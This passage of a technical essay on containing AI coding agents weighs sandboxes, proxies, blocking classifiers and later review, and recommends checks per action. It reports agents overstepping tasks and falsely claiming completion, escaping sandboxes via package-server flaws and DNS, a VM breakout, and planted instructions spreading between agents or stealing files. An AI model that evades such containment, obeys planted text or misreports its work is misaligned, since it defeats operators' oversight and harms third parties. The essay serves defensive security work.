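| Go back to a checkpoint and try again | 200 of 500 |
| Send at once and compensate afterwards | 400 of 500 |
| Hold irreversible effects, but with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 of 500 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of workflows that succeeded, so holding the messages didn't block legitimate ones. The last row shows how much the results depend on somebody labelling each tool correctly. Atomix also covers only calls that go through its adapters, so a script with its own network connection could send the email directly.

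Even a correct decision to release can leave a task half done. If an agent has to send a payment and then a confirmation, the payment may go through and the confirmation fail. Atomix can retry and report which one succeeded, but it can't guarantee that two unrelated services will either both act or both do nothing. That would require both services to support a shared commit procedure, and most don't.

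Disclosure of a secret is the hardest case because it can begin with a read. Staging the agent's file changes doesn't stop the agent from opening a private key, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent reads a protected path. KAIROS restricts where the key may go after it is read, but it allows traffic to the model's provider, and whatever the agent reads normally becomes part of its next message to the model. An operator who doesn't want the provider to receive the key has to block the read or run the model inside the same boundary as the agent.

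## What blocking checks miss and what later review adds

A blocking check applies its operator's rules to the actions that reach it. Harm still gets through when the rules permit it or the check has a flaw, and some harm begins only after the check has approved a file. By reviewing the agent's work afterwards, the operator can find some of this harm without slowing the agent down.

### A theft through an approved address

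Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, and a proxy lets that code connect only to addresses on an approved list. Anthropic's API has to be on the list, because Cowork can't work without it. Anthropic learned from an outside report that an attacker could use this entry to steal files. In the reported case, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list.

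All the traffic went through the check, and the upload broke no rule. The rule was too broad because it named only a destination, which all customers of Anthropic's API share. Anthropic had thought of the list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capabilities, since approving an address approves everything a program can do there.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data themselves. Anthropic couldn't run the check on its own servers, because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other API client. However, code with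 full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy.

The same mistake turns up elsewhere. Willison (2026) describes a flaw that Parameter Labs found in ChatGPT's previews of web pages. OpenAI let scripts load from only a few sites, but one of those sites would send back a script that an attacker had supplied. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, gives the example of an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions limited which part of the service it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on.

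A tighter rule names the account and the operation as well as the host. It might let the agent download code from one project on a code-hosting site but not upload to any other account there. Enforcing this requires a proxy that can decrypt the traffic and interpret each service's requests, and in Anthropic's experience, flaws tend to appear in custom proxies. Even this rule misses harm that depends only on content. If an agent may email customers from the company's account, an email that falsely promises a refund uses the approved host, account and operation.

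### Files that do harm later

Pillar Security published research in July 2026 in which the agent never left its sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside later ran (Miner, 2026, *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*). The weak point is a program on the host that reads the agent's output, as Fadilpašić (2026) also reported in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*.

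Operators can fix this by treating any file that another program will act on as a program, including commit hooks, build settings and editor settings. They can make these files read-only for the agent, stage changes to them, or run the programs that read them inside the sandbox too. But operators have to know which files these are, and each new development tool may add some.

Anthropic expects a related problem as agents keep more information between sessions. If an attacker gets an instruction into an agent's saved memory, the agent reloads it every time it starts. A check might have approved the instruction when it was saved weeks earlier because it looked harmless. Anthropic thinks classifiers that inspect saved memory at startup will need to become more common.

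### Flaws in the gateway and the virtual machine

According to Green, agents in the 2026 incident at OpenAI reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server, their only permitted way out. OpenAI likewise reports that its models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure.

Virtual machines can fail as well. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) says he thinks this approach won't work. He quotes a post from the security company Trail of Bits, whose author had GPT 5.6-Cyber try to break out of a virtual machine. The author had suspected that the model would succeed, and wrote that "the frequency and manner of its success removed all doubt." The author concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many features an agent can attack, including ordinary ones such as a display.

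The Trail of Bits result fits poorly with Anthropic's report from May that the hypervisors in its products had been dependable, but Anthropic was describing what had failed in its products, while Trail of Bits asked a model built for cybersecurity to escape. An operator whose agent has strong hacking skills should give more weight to the Trail of Bits result. A virtual machine is still a much better boundary than a tool-call hook. The operator should also remove the display and every other device the agent doesn't need, install security fixes quickly, and keep valuable credentials off the host.

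A flaw in the gateway also makes its log unreliable, because the log may contain only approved requests while the agent sends others through the flaw. A separate record of network traffic, kept on another machine, would still include a connection to an unapproved address. The operator would see that record only after the connection, but without it might never find out about the flaw.

### What isolation hides from security staff

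Cowork's virtual machine also shuts out endpoint detection software, which companies use to monitor the processes on employees' computers. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but these may not satisfy a company whose compliance rules depend on that monitoring.

An operator can still monitor the shared folder and the network traffic from outside the virtual machine, and the agent can't switch this monitoring off from inside. It shows which files changed and which hosts the code contacted, but not which program inside the machine was responsible. To find that out, the operator has to put a sensor in the virtual machine and send its events out as they happen. An agent that took full control of the machine could falsify later events, but not those already sent.

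### How often people and classifiers misjudge an action

Fixed rules don't settle every action, so a person or a model has to judge the rest. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Its auto mode classifier catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

The classifier's clearest advantage over a user is that it doesn't get tired. The 83% and 93% figures don't show that it is better than an attentive user, because they are shares of different things. The 83% is a share of actions already known to be overeager. The 93% is a share of all prompts, and most of those requests were probably harmless, so it doesn't measure how many bad actions users approved.

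Misses add up over a long session. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that the classifier stops all of *n* overeager actions is

0.83ⁿ

The chance of stopping all four such actions is about 47%, so it's slightly more likely than not that at least one got through. With ten, the chance of stopping them all falls to about 16%. Real misses probably aren't independent, because an agent that tries the same thing again may get the same result. Repeating an action is therefore less dangerous than the formula suggests, but the risk is closer to the formula's estimate when an agent tries a different method each time.

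False alarms are also a problem. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, then in 100,000 actions the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 overeager ones and also block about 400 harmless ones. A person reviewing the blocked actions would find nearly five harmless ones for every overeager one, and might soon approve them as readily as Claude Code's users approved its prompts.

Attackers can exploit a small error rate by trying repeatedly. Anthropic reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark for planted instructions, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time in a single attempt and about 5–6% after 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted. That model is no longer Anthropic's best, so the figures may have changed.

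A blocking check can even prevent an agent from stopping an attack. Willison reports that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found an attack on auto mode that by Rehberger's count worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed that a hostile program was running and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command, even though the classifier had allowed the program to start. An operator therefore needs a way to stop the agent's programs that doesn't need the classifier's approval, such as shutting down the virtual machine from outside.

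Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. That seems right, because a classifier that catches 83% of overeager actions prevents a lot of trouble, but an operator can't rely on it to rule out an irreversible action.

### The case for reviewing afterwards

The best argument for later review is hindsight. A check before an action can use only what has happened so far, but someone who reviews the session later may also know whether the tests passed, whether the user objected and what the agent did next. KAIROS gets some of this benefit by holding an effect back, but it has to decide by the end of the task, while a reviewer can wait for as long as the operator keeps the records.

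Apollo Research's *Watcher* describes the vendor's own product, which combines both kinds of monitoring for coding agents. Its blocking monitors intercept a tool call and allow it, refuse it or ask a person. Its trailing monitors review the work afterwards. A model periodically reads a stretch of the session in the background and scores it from 1 to 10 on nine types of failure, with higher scores being worse. The failures include working outside the request, inventing information and ignoring the user's corrections.

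In an example from Apollo, a user asks an agent to fix a login bug. The agent fixes it, then starts to restructure a related module, rewrites the tests and announces that everything works. Each edit stays inside the project and could be reasonable by itself, but the sequence goes beyond the request, and the agent hasn't confirmed that the result works. The trailing monitor gives it 7 for overstepping the task and 6 for claiming to be finished too early. When a score exceeds a limit the user has set, the product can add a message to the agent's conversation reminding it what the user asked for.

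Apollo says agents generally follow such reminders, though less reliably when they have already committed to the wrong approach. The scores in the login example illustrate the method and aren't test results. Because a reminder works only if the agent complies, it doesn't contain the agent and is a poor response to theft, though it is a good way to handle an unnecessary rewrite.

The agent doesn't wait for a monitor that reviews its actions afterwards, so the operator can use a larger model and give it more of the session to read. A blocking monitor has to work quickly. Apollo's product settles easy cases with fixed rules, sends others to a small model that receives only the user's latest message, and uses its full evaluator only for the rest. Most safe actions clear in less than two seconds, and Apollo puts the total delay at 1–5%. That delay is bearable, but Apollo achieves it by checking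 most actions only briefly. Reviewing the whole session later takes computing time and money, but the developer can keep working.

Docker's *17,600 Actions*, also from a vendor, similarly argues that thousands of actions can each look plausible while the agent drifts from its task. Docker therefore recommends evaluating sequences and bursts of activity. A blocking monitor can do some of this by counting, as the budget in David and colleagues' contracts does, but someone has to decide in advance what to count. A reviewer can notice a pattern that no rule covers, and the operator can then write one for it.

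Later review can also find places where the boundary is missing. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic checked the records of 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs. As Willison recounts, it found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had attacked real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the internet available. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Better rules in a blocking check wouldn't have helped if no check stood between those runs and the internet, but the review revealed the mistake in how people had set up the environment.

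It would be hard to find six runs among 141,006 by interrupting people as the runs happened. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless runs would produce about 560 false alarms. Each would stop an agent or distract a person during live work, whereas a small team could read 560 transcripts afterwards over a few weeks. The comparison is rough because auto mode's 0.4% applies to commands, not whole runs, but it shows why a tolerable false-alarm rate depends so much on timing.

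The delay had a drawback, however. The earliest of the three incidents took place in April, and Anthropic reported them at the end of July. In one, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Automated scanners got it removed an hour later, which protected anyone who would have installed it after that, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

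Later review may be enough for mistakes that people can reverse. If an agent renames the wrong function in its own copy of a project, a reviewer can restore the old name afterward. Asking a person to approve every rename would take more time than the occasional repair, and would leave that person with less attention for dangerous requests.

### When the log contains no sign of a theft

Later review depends on evidence, and a well-aimed attack may leave very little. If an instruction planted in text that a tool returns, such as a project's README file, leads the agent to give data away, the log contains only an authorised call. Anthropic writes that "there's no after-the-fact signal to find," so it uses a small, fast classifier to inspect this text before the model reads it, even though the check adds delay and sometimes fails.

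Anthropic's remark is true of a log that records only the calls, but somewhat too strong for a fuller one. In the approved-address case, an entry with only the destination would have looked normal, but one that also identified the key would have shown that the request used someone else's account. A record of everything the agent had read would also have contained the planted instruction, which a reviewer could have connected to the request.

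The operator has to choose what to record before knowing what will matter. Keeping every tool result would help an investigator, but the log would contain the same secrets as the agent's conversation and would need similar protection. If the attacker's instruction arrives through the user, as in Anthropic's February exercise, even the complete record shows a user asking for something and an agent doing it, so a reviewer would have to recognise that the request itself was suspicious.

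### Whether a better sandbox would be enough

The incidents of 2026 started an argument about whether stronger sandboxes can contain capable agents. Green took up the question in September and describes the work as mostly judging other people's arguments.

One side treats containment as an engineering problem with known solutions. Brooker (2026) argues for a strict, deterministic control that restricts which tools an agent can call and how it can use them. Brooker thinks better prompts and alignment help, but that keeping this control outside the agent matters most. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, thinks an open model from 2025 with suitable tools could have made an escape like the one in the OpenAI incident in most networks. He says the incident is surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

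Some of the facts Green lists support this view. OpenAI rebuilt the package server in July without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. Alderson, in *ai safety vs security*, had expected trouble from badly configured sandboxes on ordinary users' machines and was surprised to see it at the leading laboratories. A Harvard researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) also wants stronger sandboxes, but points out that a company has reasons to keep the details of its sandbox private, and that outside experts can't find the weaknesses in a design they haven't seen.

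The other side doubts that careful engineering will keep up. OpenAI's agents also found previously unknown flaws, which no operator could have patched in time. In September, after the July repairs, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. DNS is so basic that people may forget it can carry messages. The Trail of Bits test suggests that virtual machines have similar weak points.

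Green also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the quality of any one sandbox. OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another, but the agents discovered that they could leave instructions in a shared package cache, and those instructions changed what other agents did. Green asks readers to imagine people's personal agents in place of the training runs, and email, Slack and shared documents in place of the cache. That setup has "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs", a worm being a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. In this case, each agent that obeyed a planted instruction would pass on a copy of it. Green notes that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will spread such instructions, though as of September nobody had seen a case outside a test.

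Isolating each agent more strictly wouldn't stop this, because the instruction would travel through a channel the operator left open on purpose, such as the email that an email agent has to read and send. Anthropic describes a version of the same problem within a team of agents, where one agent may trust another's summary more than the web page it came from. If the page contained an attacker's instruction, the summary could give it extra authority.

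The first side seems right about agents with a narrow job. A coding agent on one project that needs only a few hosts can work behind a tight boundary. Weak boundaries also explain much of what happened at OpenAI. The worm argument is stronger for agents that exchange free text with many others. Operators can reduce that exchange by giving each agent its own package cache and treating text from other agents as untrusted. Somebody also needs to review traffic across the whole group, because a spreading instruction may look like an ordinary message in any single agent's log.

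Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has seen the incidents largely as a crisis of alignment. They present their own view as a middle ground between that community's and cybersecurity's. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for "contained systems whose behavior we can observe" (Sabin, 2026, *Forget the sandbox*). A practical design for a coding agent has to provide both containment and observation, and the operator has to decide which actions need which kind of check.

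### Dividing the checks for one project

Suppose a small company runs a coding agent in a virtual machine that contains a copy of one project. The company can *allow and log* an action, *stage* it until somebody reviews the result, or *block* it until somebody approves it. Apollo blocks a single action if it can cause irreversible harm, and leaves patterns that emerge over time to trailing monitors. Docker also favours very little friction for routine, reversible actions and explicit authorisation for external and destructive ones.

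A rough calculation shows why. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *q* the share of harmful actions that a check would stop, *H* the harm that would remain even after a later repair, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking before the action is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*

The following numbers are illustrative and assume *q* is 83%. If one edit in 100 is a mistake that takes five minutes to repair, checking an edit saves 2.5 seconds on average. A person who needs ten seconds to read each edit would spend more time than they save. If one database deletion in 1,000 is a mistake that causes a 30-hour outage like the one at PocketOS, checking a deletion saves about 90 seconds on average, which is more than a 30-second approval takes.

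The formula applies only to accidents, because an attacker doesn't act at random and will choose whichever action the operator left unchecked. The formula also leaves out the harm of wrongly refusing good work. For an irreversible action that an attacker would want, the company should use a fixed limit even if the average saving looks small.

| Action | What to do | What to look for in later review |
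|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the workspace | Allow and log | Work outside the request, and tests that the agent weakened or deleted |
| Install a package | Stage | Packages new to the company, and connections made during installation |
| Push to a shared branch | Stage | Large changes that a person approved very quickly |
| Send a request to an unknown host | Block first | Repeated refusals, which may reveal a missing rule or an attack |
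| Delete a production database | Block first | Whether each approved deletion matched the original request |

*Workspace edits* are frequent, and they are easy to undo because the agent is working on a copy. The log should keep each version of the file, since file watcher events don't contain the text. The company should stage any edit to a commit hook, build setting or other file that a trusted program will run.

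Installing a package is riskier than it looks because it brings in outside code and may run some of it immediately. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) discusses researchers who traced such installs with a beacon, a piece of code that reports back when it runs. The installs involved coding agents including Claude, Codex and Hermes. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, says that agents treat vendors' documentation as fact and that the people supervising them don't question it either. A permission prompt would therefore offer little protection.

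The company can let the agent install a new package in a disposable environment that contains no credentials and can reach only the package server. The package becomes part of the real project only after a review. Waiting a day before accepting any newly published version would also help. The malicious package that Claude uploaded was gone from PyPI after an hour, so a company with this rule would never have installed it. Urgent security fixes need an exception, which a person can approve. The agent should be able to download from the package server but not upload to it, so that it can't leave messages there for other agents.

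A push to a shared branch adds the agent's commits to a version of the project that other people use. Version control can reverse a bad commit, but colleagues may already have built on it, and at some companies a push automatically deploys the software. Apollo observes that the danger depends on what the agent is pushing and where. The agent should push to a separate branch, and a person should merge the work after reading the changes and test results.

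Even the separate branch needs a check before the push. If a commit contains a password, anyone who can read the branch may have copied it by the time a reviewer finds it, so a scanner should look for secrets first. Many build servers also run new code as soon as it arrives. If the build server holds credentials, the agent's code could use them before anyone has reviewed it, so the company should build agent branches without those credentials.

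A request to an unknown host can leak a secret permanently. Even a request that only fetches a page can do this, because the agent can put data in the URL. Staging won't work if the agent needs the real reply, so the proxy should refuse the request and let the agent ask for access. A person can then approve the host for a particular account and operation. The same rule has to cover DNS. The proxy can look up approved names itself, and the virtual machine should have no other way to send lookups out.

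Refused requests are useful evidence for the later review. If the agent requests the same documentation site every day, the company probably needs to add it to the list of allowed sites. If it requests an address that appears nowhere in the task, somebody should check what the agent read just before the request.

Deleting a production database should require a credential that the agent doesn't have. Anthropic notes that an operator can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can write to production. The agent can prepare the deletion and explain why it is necessary, but a person runs it from a separate account after checking the database's name and how many records it contains. These requests should be rare enough for that person to read each one carefully. The company should also choose a provider that keeps deleted data for a few days, and store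 its backups where neither the agent nor the person's deletion can affect them.
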